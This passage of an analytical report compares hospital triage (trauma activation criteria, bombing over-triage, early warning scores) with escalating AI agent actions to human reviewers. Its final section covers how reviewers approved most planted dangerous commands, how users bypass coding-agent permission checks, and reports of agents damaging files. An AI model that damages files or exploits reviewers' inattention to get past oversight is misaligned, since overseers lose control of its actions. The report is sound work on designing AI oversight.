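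- *Under-triaged patients who did well.* Among patients with major trauma, 32% of those who got the full team died, compared with about 4% of those who got a smaller response. The groups differed before treatment began, since the full team saw the patients with the worst vital signs, so the gap doesn't measure what the team achieved. It does suggest that the criteria found the patients in most immediate danger.

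Some of the under-triaged patients were serious cases, however. In Davis and colleagues' paper, about 13% of them needed an operation to open the skull, the same share as among patients who got the full team. But only seven of the 160 operations began more than four hours after admission, which the researchers counted as a delay.

Schellenberg reports something similar from another trauma centre. Its under-triage rate was 16% in one year, but only 14% of the under-triaged patients died in hospital or needed emergency surgery or an urgent procedure to block a bleeding vessel. Under-triage appears more dangerous when crews take a severely injured patient to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre than when the patient gets the smaller team at a trauma centre, where trauma surgeons are still in the building. Davis and colleagues cite a study of 1,112 patients in which the odds of death were 3.8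 times as high for those whom crews did not initially take to a trauma centre.

Ignoring the criteria also seems risky. Tignanelli and colleagues (2018) examined an earlier list of six minimum criteria and linked failure to follow it to deaths among under-triaged patients. This supports using the criteria, but it doesn't show whether reducing a hospital's under-triage rate from 8% to 4% saves lives.

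### What over-triage costs in ordinary times

When a hospital has staff to spare, the main cost of over-triage is money. In the seven American regions, Newgard and colleagues found that treating a patient at a top-level trauma centre cost an average of $5,590 more than at an ordinary hospital, after adjusting for injuries and other differences. Even for minor injuries, the difference was $4,833. They estimated that the regions could save up to $136.7 million a year, about 40% of what they spent on acute injury care, by sending low-risk patients elsewhere.

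The $136.7 million estimate measures the cost of taking patients to major trauma centres when they met none of the field triage criteria, though it is often read as the cost of cautious triage. Over three years, 248,342 patients met none of the criteria, and 85,155 of them went to major trauma centres anyway, largely because they asked to or because the centre was nearby. The criteria also flagged 45,663 patients who turned out not to be seriously injured. Newgard and colleagues left these patients out of the savings because no system could avoid all such errors, so the cost of the criteria's own false alarms would be additional.

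The saving also depends on ordinary hospitals having room for the extra patients, and on trauma centres surviving the lost income. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers Among Patients With Minor Injuries*, a Canadian study, found a much smaller difference. Patients with minor injuries who were transferred to trauma centres cost 6.5% more over 30 days than similar patients admitted to ordinary hospitals, or about CAD$1.09 million a year in total. The true difference is probably larger, because some of the transferred patients might otherwise have gone straight home.

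Cost also affects the choice of how to reduce under-triage. A hospital system can tell doctors to lower their threshold for transferring patients, which catches more serious injuries but also sends more minor ones, or it can train them to discriminate better between the two. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* modelled both. Better discrimination cost $62,799 for each additional year of life in full health compared with current practice. Lowering the threshold cost $104,975 per additional year compared with better discrimination. This ranking depends on the model's built-in assumption that a lower threshold would add more over-triage.

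### Smaller teams for less urgent cases

Trauma centres limit the resources used on false alarms by offering more than two levels of response. In Fresno, the full team includes a senior trauma surgeon and assembles within 15 minutes. A "limited" activation brings two surgical trainees within 30 minutes, and a "consultation" brings one. Emergency physicians attend all three, and the trainees must discuss every limited activation with the senior surgeon within 30 minutes of seeing the patient.

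During the study, 27% of patients got the full team, 15% a limited activation and 58% a consultation. If Fresno had sent the full team to all 7,031 patients, it would have over-triaged the 4,749 without major trauma, or 68% of activations. With three tiers, it over-triaged 848, but 1,256 people with major trauma started with a smaller team.

Whether those 1,256 count as errors depends partly on the definition used. Davis and colleagues describe another trauma centre that reported cutting under-triage from 15% to 5%. That centre counted a severely injured patient as under-triaged only if neither its major nor its modified team had responded. Fresno's stricter definition would also have counted every severely injured patient seen only by the modified team.

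Tiers also let doctors correct a high first rating. UTHealth Houston's *Trauma Team Activation* allows the emergency physician and the trauma surgeon to jointly downgrade a top-level activation once they have examined the patient and seen the first scans. A strict maximum rule, such as AgentTrust's, has no step for lowering a rating after further review.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to drop the criteria that cause most of them. At the Swiss centre, removing the criterion that applied to all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 unnecessary activations but missed eight additional severely injured patients, a ratio of about 32 to one. For a hospital deciding whether to keep the criterion, that ratio is more useful than the centre's overall over-triage rate of 76%.

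### Why agent systems cannot borrow the number

Accepting 35% over-triage makes sense only if the system has spare capacity, among other conditions. A trauma team that assembles for a patient with bruises can usually stand down before the next ambulance arrives. That may not hold in mass-casualty events, which the 2021 guideline excludes. A person who reviews agent actions all day may have no spare capacity even in ordinary times, and may read less carefully when almost every request is harmless.

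Trauma centres also find out fairly soon whether their triage was right. Doctors examine the patient whichever team responds, and coders usually calculate the severity score after discharge. Under the 2014 manual, hospitals were to review possible triage errors every quarter, and Fresno gave staff feedback on activation errors as they happened. Outcomes are harder to observe for agents. An action that a reviewer rejects never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm, and a data leak from an approved action may go unnoticed for months.

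The largest difference is the base rate. Serious injuries made up between 4% and 32% of cases in the three groups above, whereas harmful actions may be far rarer in an agent's everyday work. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. If a checker catches 95% of the harmful ones, in line with the 5% limit on misses, the 35% limit on over-triage can mean two things.

- *35% of escalations.* The checker may raise about five false alarms alongside its 9.5 correct flags. Its false-alarm rate has to stay near 0.05%. AgentTrust's rules, at 2.1%, would raise about 210 false alarms, roughly forty times too many.
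- *35% of harmless actions.* The checker may raise about 3,500 false alarms. Reviewers would find one harmful action in every 370 or so escalations, and the system would still be within the limit.

The under-triage limit is just as unreliable when the rate is calculated by dividing by the number of actions not escalated, as in the Matrix method. A system that escalated nothing would let all 10 harmful actions through and still have an under-triage rate of only 0.1%.

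## Does over-triage cost lives when many casualties arrive at once?

While a trauma centre has staff to spare, over-triage mostly costs money. After a bombing, dozens of injured people may reach one hospital within an hour, and a surgeon examining a patient with bruises can't help one who is bleeding internally. Some disaster surgeons have therefore argued that over-triage causes deaths. Their main evidence is a strong correlation between over-triage and deaths across about ten sets of bombings, but later simulations suggest that the effect depends on what caused the over-triage.

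### The bombing studies

Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, collected published reports on 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. Of the 2,934 people who survived the blasts, 881 were hospitalized and 40 later died. Frykberg and Tepas could grade the injuries of 1,339 survivors, and 251 of them were critically injured. All 31 later deaths in the graded group were among these 251, which gives a "critical mortality" of 12.4%. This measure leaves out people with minor injuries, who rarely die and would make any hospital's results look good.

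Over-triage averaged 59% of the patients whom rescuers evacuated or hospitals admitted, while under-triage averaged only 0.05% of the survivors who stayed out of hospital. Across the major bombings, critical mortality rose linearly with over-triage. Differences in over-triage could statistically account for about 85% of the variation in critical mortality (r² = 0.845).

*Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) repeated the analysis with ten entries. Over-triage here is the share of patients sent for immediate care who had no critical injury.

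| Event | Over-triage | Critically injured survivors | Deaths among them | Critical mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford pubs, 1974 | 8% | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 20% | 113 | 5 | 4% |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 52 | 5 | 10% |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 47% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 56% | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Birmingham pubs, 1974 | 57% | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Bologna, 1980 | 73% | 48 | 11 | 23% |
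| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 75% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 79% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Beirut, 1983 | 80% | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| All ten | 53% | 294 | 37 | 12.6% |

The correlation is 0.92, almost the same as in 1988. In a straight-line fit to the ten entries, critical mortality rises by about 4.6 percentage points for every 10-point rise in over-triage. But the second analysis adds little independent support, because eight of the ten entries date from before the first paper and probably contributed to it.

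### How minor injuries could delay care for severe ones

Frykberg's explanation has four steps:

1. A bomb kills most of the worst-injured people at once. In the indoor bombings he reviewed, only 9% to 22% of survivors had critical injuries. The others tend to reach hospital first, and in large numbers.
2. If triage staff mark many of these people as urgent, they take up trauma bays, surgeons, operating rooms and scanners.
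3. Critically injured patients then wait for treatment, or staff take longer to notice them in the crowd.
4. Their condition worsens, and some die who would have survived with prompt care.

He therefore advises hospitals to sort patients a second time before admitting them, avoid CT scans, and give only "minimal acceptable care" until the rush subsides. A scan can reveal that a patient is in the wrong category, but Roberge and Berger (2020) point out in a simulation paper that scans take time and scanners are scarce. Using scans to correct over-triage can therefore use up capacity that over-triage has already strained.

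Oslo protected that capacity after the car bomb of July 2011. According to *The twin terrorist attacks in Norway on July 22, 2011* (2012), the explosion caused 98 casualties, and only ten went to the trauma centre. The hospital's crisis plan directed people with less severe injuries elsewhere, and Science Norway reports that the surge never overwhelmed the hospital's surgical capacity.

In a systematic review, Alruqi, Aglago and colleagues note that critically injured people have reached hospital late in mass-casualty events, and that longer delays are associated with higher mortality. They note that the causes of the delays are unclear, so this doesn't show that over-triage was responsible.

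### How much capacity a false alarm uses

Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues quantified the second and third steps in *How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (2005). They built a computer model of a large American trauma centre's disaster plan and ran it with simulated casualties based on 223 patients an Israeli hospital had treated after 22 bombings. The model scored each critical patient's level of care from six variables describing the trauma team and its access to facilities.

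The level of care stayed nearly flat as more patients arrived, then fell steeply once arrivals passed a certain rate. Hirshberg and colleagues call that rate the surge capacity, and it was 4.6 critical patients an hour with the staff and rooms immediately available. Over-triage of 50% reduced it to 3.8, and 75% reduced it to 2.7.

These figures imply that each false alarm reduces capacity by between a fifth and a quarter of a critical patient at both 50% and 75% over-triage, assuming that 4.6 is the capacity with no over-triage. At 50%, one non-critical patient takes up an urgent place for every critical one, and at 75% three do. A few false alarms are therefore tolerable, but a large number can displace critical patients.

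The loss matters only when arrivals come close to capacity. Frykberg cites an earlier simulation by Hirshberg's group in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes. At the rate just calculated, that cut would make room for about one more critical patient every two hours, which would make little difference unless the hospital was nearly full. The 2005 model also measured quality of care, not deaths.

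### Weaknesses in the correlation

The ten entries include only 37 deaths, and three entries have one death each. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. Frykberg's table lists one death among three critically injured survivors at Cu Chi, but his text lists three deaths among the evacuated. For Buenos Aires, his text lists 41 hospitalized survivors, 14 of them critically injured, which would make over-triage about 66% instead of 56%. Small numbers alone do not explain the pattern, however, because the correlation is still 0.94 without the three single-death entries.

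The settings differ in ways that affect both over-triage and mortality rates. In Beirut, a truck bomb brought down a barracks, killed the unit's doctor and left survivors under sniper fire. Six of the seven later deaths were among people whom rescuers reached and treated more than six hours after the blast, and one was among the 65 whom a naval surgical team treated early. There was no secure hospital nearby, so nearly everyone had to go abroad for treatment, whatever their injuries. Frykberg accepts that over-triage was unavoidable in Beirut and Cu Chi, and that accurate triage would have made less difference there. Isolation may have raised over-triage and mortality independently.

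Leaving out those two events reduces the correlation only to about 0.90, but the remaining events also differ from one another. The Craigavon entry combines patients whom one hospital in Northern Ireland treated over several years, so its low over-triage and low mortality may partly reflect the absence of a sudden rush. More generally, staff in an overwhelmed hospital may both sort and treat patients badly, in which case over-triage would be a sign of the overload and not necessarily its cause.

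Differences in grading between events can also produce part of the correlation, because over-triage and critical mortality both depend on how many patients are classed as critical. At the Old Bailey, 19 people received immediate care, four of them were critical, and one of the four died. If the researchers had classed four more of the 19 as critical, over-triage would have fallen from 79% to 58% and critical mortality from 25% to 12.5%, with no change in anyone's treatment. Calculating mortality as a share of everyone sent for immediate care, which doesn't depend on the grading, lowers the correlation from 0.92 to about 0.7.

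### Why the cause of over-triage matters

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, tested whether over-triage costs lives by simulating individual patients moving through triage and treatment. The number of staffed trauma bays, each with its own operating room, set the treatment capacity, and critical patients' risk of death rose as they waited. More over-triage raised mortality among critical patients in some scenarios, lowered it in others, and could also have a mixed effect.

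An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of critical patients die with prompt care and 50% die without it. Staff treat the patients marked urgent in random order because they all have the same label. In the first row, triage marks 60% of critical patients as urgent and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Each later row changes one thing from the first, which raises over-triage from 40% to 60%.

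| Situation | Critical patients marked urgent | Others marked urgent | Over-triage | Critical mortality, room for all | Critical mortality, room for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 40% | 26% | 32% |
| More sensitive triage | 18 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 60% | 14% | 38% |
| 100 more minor casualties | 12 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 60% | 26% | 38% |
| Ten casualties minor instead of critical | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 60% | 26% | 26% |

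More sensitive triage sends six more critical patients to a surgeon but also raises 19 more false alarms. If the hospital has room for everyone marked urgent, critical mortality falls by almost half even though over-triage rises. If it can treat only 15 people promptly, the extra false alarms displace more critical patients than the more sensitive triage adds. Adding minor casualties never helps, because it lengthens the queue without identifying any more critical patients. In the last row, over-triage rises because fewer people are badly hurt, which also puts less pressure on the hospital.

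In every scenario that Hupert and colleagues ran, the ratio of critical patients to staffed treatment units affected mortality more than over-triage did. They suggest that hospitals use this ratio to judge their response to a disaster.

Surgeons including Frykberg and Hirshberg disputed the simulation. In a commentary also titled *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008) object that the simulation has casualties arriving in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens. They also object that it ties each trauma bay to an operating room, although few critical patients need surgery, and that it uses a sorting method designed for the scene of an accident instead of the hospital door. They add that real triage is a series of decisions, so later staff can correct earlier mistakes. These are reasonable objections to the model's estimates, but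 over-triage that comes with identifying more critical casualties is still different from over-triage that comes with more minor casualties.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Armstrong and colleagues accept that over-triage did less harm in recent urban disasters than in earlier or rural ones, for reasons they call unclear, but maintain that enough extra patients will overwhelm any hospital. Hupert and colleagues agree in their *Response to Armstrong et al* (2008) that mortality rises with over-triage when the number of non-critical patients grows. But they dispute that the relationship is linear, and say it depends on the number of critical patients per treatment bay.

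The London bombings of July 2005 fit this more limited claim. Ambulance crews gave priority to 55 patients, but only 20 survivors had critical injuries, so over-triage was at least 64%. Three of the 20 died, or 15%, compared with about 24% predicted by the line through Frykberg's ten points. The gap is about two deaths and could be chance. *Medical Response Planning and Triage for Mass Casualty Terrorist Bombings* (Herring and Herrmann, 2010) cites London as evidence against a link between over-triage and critical mortality, and describes how hospitals can compensate by improvising trauma beds and reassessing patients.

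Repeated sorting also has drawbacks. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* describes a computer model in which trauma teams coped about as well with a series of triage decisions, each 80% accurate, as with one perfect decision. But with repeated triage, the teams spent less time on each urgent patient and had to hand much of the treatment over to reinforcements.

### From casualties to agent actions

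False alarms take up reviewers' time just as over-triaged patients take up trauma bays. In the earlier example with one harmful action in 1,000, about 4% of AgentTrust's flags were correct, or 2% with the model judge. If dismissing a false alarm took a quarter as long as examining a real threat, false alarms would fill about 86% of reviewers' time, or 92% with the model judge. Whether that leaves enough time for the real threats depends on how many there are and how many reviewers are on duty, just as it did for critical patients and treatment bays.

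A harmful action, however, does no damage while the system holds it, whereas a bleeding patient gets worse in a queue. Delay becomes dangerous if the hold expires and the action runs, or if the held action was urgent, such as closing a security hole. Otherwise, overload lets harm through mainly when reviewers hurry and approve something they should have stopped, much as staff might fail to notice a critical patient in a crowd.

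A bombing also sends one wave of casualties, and a hospital can call in staff and catch up afterwards. Agents can produce flagged actions all day, so a team that falls slightly behind every hour never clears its backlog. Frykberg's line comes from events with over-triage between 8% and 80%, so its slope can't predict the resulting harm at the 96% and 98% in the AgentTrust example.

Operators also need to know what caused a rise in over-triage among agent actions before they can interpret it. A more sensitive check may be catching attacks that used to get through, harmless traffic may have grown, or attackers may have become less active. Only the more sensitive check would improve safety, and only if reviewers have time to do the extra reviews properly.

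## What did hospitals gain by escalating on a single abnormal reading?

Hospital wards allow a fairer comparison than the bombing studies, where the events differed in much more than triage. Researchers can apply two escalation rules to the same patients' records. Under the first rule, staff call a doctor when a patient's abnormal readings add up to enough points. Under the second, they also call when any single reading is extreme. In one English hospital group, the second rule would have given doctors 40% more calls and detected 3% more of the patients who went on to die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care.

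### How the score works

Ward staff use an early warning score to decide when a patient's vital signs are bad enough to call for help. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) set out a common score to replace the many that British hospitals were using. The common score gives each of six signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far the reading is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The table shows the scores of two invented patients.

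| | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 14 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 98% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.8°C | 0 | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 | 0 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 39 | 3 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | | 5 |

If the total is 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to involve anyone else. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and 7 or more requires an emergency team with critical care skills. Based on the total alone, Patient B would see a doctor and Patient A might not.

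The 2012 protocol also had a second trigger that, like the trauma activation criteria, a single finding could set off. A score of 3 on any one sign had the same effect as a total of 5, so both patients would get a doctor and hourly checks. Patient A may simply be a keen runner or be taking beta-blockers, and the College notes that a slow pulse can be normal in both cases.

The protocol therefore took the higher of two levels, one based on the total and one on the worst reading. A rule based only on the worst reading, with a threshold of 3, would call a doctor to Patient A but not to Patient B, whose highest score is 2. The revised edition, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), notes that a patient can reach a total of 12 without a single 3.

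The College's working group chose the thresholds for the total score after testing them on hospital records, but it based the single-sign trigger on clinical opinion. Members felt that staff should not ignore an extreme reading, such as a pulse below 40, even if everything else looked normal. ViEWS, the earlier score from which they developed NEWS, had used only the total.

### Is a single 3 as dangerous as a total of 5?

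*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested the second trigger on 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 adult stays at Portsmouth Hospitals in 2010 and 2011. At the time, the hospitals required staff to escalate only at a total of 6 or more, so a single 3 didn't automatically bring help that could have changed the patient's outcome.

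Jarvis and colleagues checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours of each set of readings. Nurses measure sicker patients more often, which could distort the results, so the researchers picked one set at random from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the odds of a bad outcome relative to a total of 5.

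| Total | Includes a single 3? | Doctor called under the 2012 protocol? | Odds of death | Odds of any of the three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. At the same total, patients with a single 3 fared somewhat worse than those without one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Patients like A, with a 3 on one sign and 0 on the others, had about a quarter the odds of patients with a total of 5, yet the protocol treated both groups the same way.

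The protocol may also have prioritized some lower-risk patients over higher-risk ones. Patients with a total score of 4 and no single 3 had higher odds of a bad outcome than those with one 3 and nothing else (0.41 against 0.25), but only the second group qualified for a doctor. The same pattern appeared for death, cardiac arrest and intensive care separately, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

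The risk depended on which sign was abnormal. A temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5, but few patients were that cold. Reduced consciousness was much more common and also seemed dangerous, though it wasn't confirmed to be riskier than a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping a single-sign trigger but setting it at more extreme readings, perhaps where the risk equals that of a total of 5. Patient A's pulse of 39 would then probably not trigger escalation.

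### Nearly a thousand calls for each extra detection

Jarvis and colleagues also applied both rules to every set of readings to estimate how often each would trigger a call to a doctor. They counted an outcome as detected if the rule would have triggered at least one call in the 24 hours before it.

| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
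| Outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Calls per detected outcome | 74 | 100 |

The second trigger adds 87 calls and 0.09 detections a day, or about 970 extra calls for each extra detection. Because the published figures are rounded, the true ratio could be from about 860 to 1,100. The average in the last row is much lower, at 100 calls per detection, because it also counts the patients whom the total would have found anyway. The 970 is the same kind of figure as the 440 extra false alarms per extra catch in the AgentTrust example, except that it includes repeat calls about the same patient.

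The single-reading trigger increased detections by 3% and cut the share of outcomes missed by about two-fifths, from 6.4% to 3.7%. A hospital with doctors to spare might reasonably want that. The absolute gain was small because the total score alone already detected nearly all outcomes, partly through repeated measurement. With only one random set of readings per stay, the total score detected 70.5% of outcomes, and adding the single-reading trigger raised this to 75.2%. Over a whole day of readings, many patients whose total score was below 5 at one check probably reached 5 at another.

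Jarvis and colleagues counted how often past readings would have crossed each threshold. No one made the extra calls, and a real ward might combine several calls about one patient. They warn that the added work could cause alarm fatigue, draw doctors away from sicker patients and disturb sleep, but they didn't measure these harms or the benefit of a call. Their analysis counts a detected death as a success even if no doctor could have prevented it, and it doesn't count bringing the doctor several hours sooner as a benefit if the total would also have reached 5 before the outcome.

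Staff judgement may have made a single score of 3 look safer than it is. Nurses could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming reading may have worried them more than several mildly abnormal ones. If patients with one alarming reading got more treatment as a result, fewer of them would have died. The results also come from a single hospital group, and several of the researchers had helped develop ViEWS, which used only the total score. Some of them, or their wives, held shares in the company whose software recorded the readings.

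The paper averages its daily figures over 488 days, although its admission and discharge dates span only 398. If the day count is wrong, the figures for daily calls and detections would change in the same proportion, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

### A lower tier for the single sign

The College cited the Portsmouth findings when it revised the score in 2017. It kept the single-sign trigger but moved it to a new "low–medium" tier, ranked below the tier for a total score of 5 or 6.

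| | Single 3, total below 5 | Total of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Urgent review by a clinician trained to assess acute illness; hourly checks | The same |
| 2017 | The patient's own medical team reviews and decides whether to escalate; hourly checks | The medical team is told at once, and a clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment; hourly checks |

The change is smaller than it looks, because in the 2017 edition the College still describes the response to a single 3 as urgent and expects a ward doctor to carry it out in most cases. Jarvis and colleagues had proposed a larger cut as one option, with a single 3 leading to more frequent checks but no call. The College also describes a single 3 as "very unusual", but in the Portsmouth data it would have accounted for 87 of 307 daily calls, or 28%.

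Another change in the same edition probably increased the number of single 3s. A patient who was awake but newly confused used to score 0 for consciousness, and now scores 3. If staff can't tell whether the confusion is new, they must assume that it is. The College made this change because new confusion can be a sign of serious infection or lack of oxygen.

Some hospitals still treat a total score of 5 and any single score of 3 alike, escalating care for either. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports that clinicians widely use these thresholds.

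### Competing for the same doctors

A later, larger study, *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022), covered 100,362 admissions to a hospital in Birmingham in 2018 and 2019. The hospital recorded the revised score but still used an older one to trigger alerts, so the new thresholds had little influence on treatment. The researchers counted deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours, and excluded scores recorded while a patient was under a decision not to attempt resuscitation.

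Their main analysis used only the first score of each patient's day. The counts show the extra burden of the single-sign trigger compared with lowering the total score that triggers a call. Jarvis and colleagues had graphed the same comparison and found that the single-sign trigger needed more calls to detect the same number of outcomes.

| Rule | Alerts | Outcomes detected, of 580 | Extra alerts per extra detection |
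|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 (46%) | – |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 21,833 | 288 (50%) | 402 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 (55%) | 254 |

Both changes in the table catch more patients, but lowering the total score needed for an alert adds fewer alerts for each extra patient caught. The single-sign trigger found only 20 extra outcomes, so chance could account for part of this difference. Even so, these data give a hospital that wants to miss fewer patients no reason to prefer the single-sign trigger.

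The detection rates are far below Portsmouth's 94% because the rule was applied to only one reading a day, and because the analysis excluded patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care. The ratio of 402 is not directly comparable with Portsmouth's 970 because Portsmouth's covers every reading. When Pankhurst and colleagues counted every reading, the single-sign trigger raised alerts from 37.6 to 52.9 per 100 patients a day, a 41% rise that is almost identical to Portsmouth's.

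The first score of the day misses about half of the outcomes, so the hospital also needs other ways to find patients who are getting worse, such as ward rounds and patients' own reports of symptoms. Pankhurst and colleagues argue that these depend on the same staff who answer the alerts. If each response takes an hour, a threshold of 5 would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients, and the single-sign trigger would raise that to 11.0. Allowing only one response per patient per day would reduce the figures to 2.6 and 4.0. These are rough estimates because the one-hour assumption comes from a single Dutch study of a specialist team.

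The researchers conclude that so many alerts could divert doctors from other routes to clinical review and wear down their attention, though they observed neither effect. They have the same concern about a total score of 5 by itself, and would not support using it for every inpatient at their hospital. Electronic records may make the problem worse because they can send every alert automatically, while nurses using paper charts often held some back. Some hospitals have restored that filter. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that they may let senior ward nurses cancel an alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan.

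### Why the total works well on a ward

Serious illness usually disturbs several vital signs at once. In 2012, the Royal College of Physicians described a serious disturbance in only one sign as uncommon. The total score therefore detects most dangerous illness, and an isolated extreme reading is often harmless. The risk dimensions of an agent's action may not rise together. Deleting the old branches, for example, scored high only on reversibility. Using summed scores in agent systems therefore requires separate evidence.

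Nurses also measure patients again within hours, and more often once a score rises. A patient who scores 4 at noon can reach 5 by evening, while there is still time to call a doctor. An agent's deletion runs only once, so if a check underrates it, no later reading can correct the mistake in time.

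## How well do people review agent actions when nearly all are harmless?

Escalating a harmful action prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects it. In an experiment with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. Older research on hospital drug alerts and searches for rare objects gives reasons to take that figure seriously, although the experiment has several weaknesses.

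### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before running commands. Anthropic then switched most subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier built on a language model checks actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment that supported the change.

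A research vendor hired testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had stopped.

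| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped every command that either the tester or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

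People did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. For a tester who had already seen 50 prompts, at most about 2% of the prompts so far were dangerous. This share is close to the 2% precision in the earlier AgentTrust example, so in this respect the experiment resembles the workload that a maximum rule can create.

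### Limits of the experiment

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that no command could do damage in a study environment. A developer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than many real harmful actions. The rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

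Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how much reviewers differ. The 13.6% catch rate could come from a small group who stop nearly every dangerous command, or from a large group who each pay attention about one time in seven. An employer could select good reviewers in the first case but not in the second.

The fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers, and Anthropic does not describe randomly assigning how many prompts they saw first. Those who had been through 50 prompts may have had duller tasks or clicked quickly from the start. The decline is consistent with long sessions wearing people down, but it doesn't prove that they do.

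Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every harmful command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on employees' real tool calls, but the classifier has changed since then. Anthropic concedes in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment didn't include a group told to check carefully, so it doesn't show how well such people would do.

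### What developers do at work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The earlier post put the figure at 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, which Anthropic treats as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

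Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice removes almost as much protection. The article doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had largely switched off the checks on commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks bypassed, so their users had no prompt at which to stop an action.

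*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

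Higher stakes did not seem to help either. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than the rest for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or concern. People who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more casually, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, but they make it less likely that the testers in Anthropic's experiment did badly only because they had nothing at stake.

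### Harm in flagged sessions

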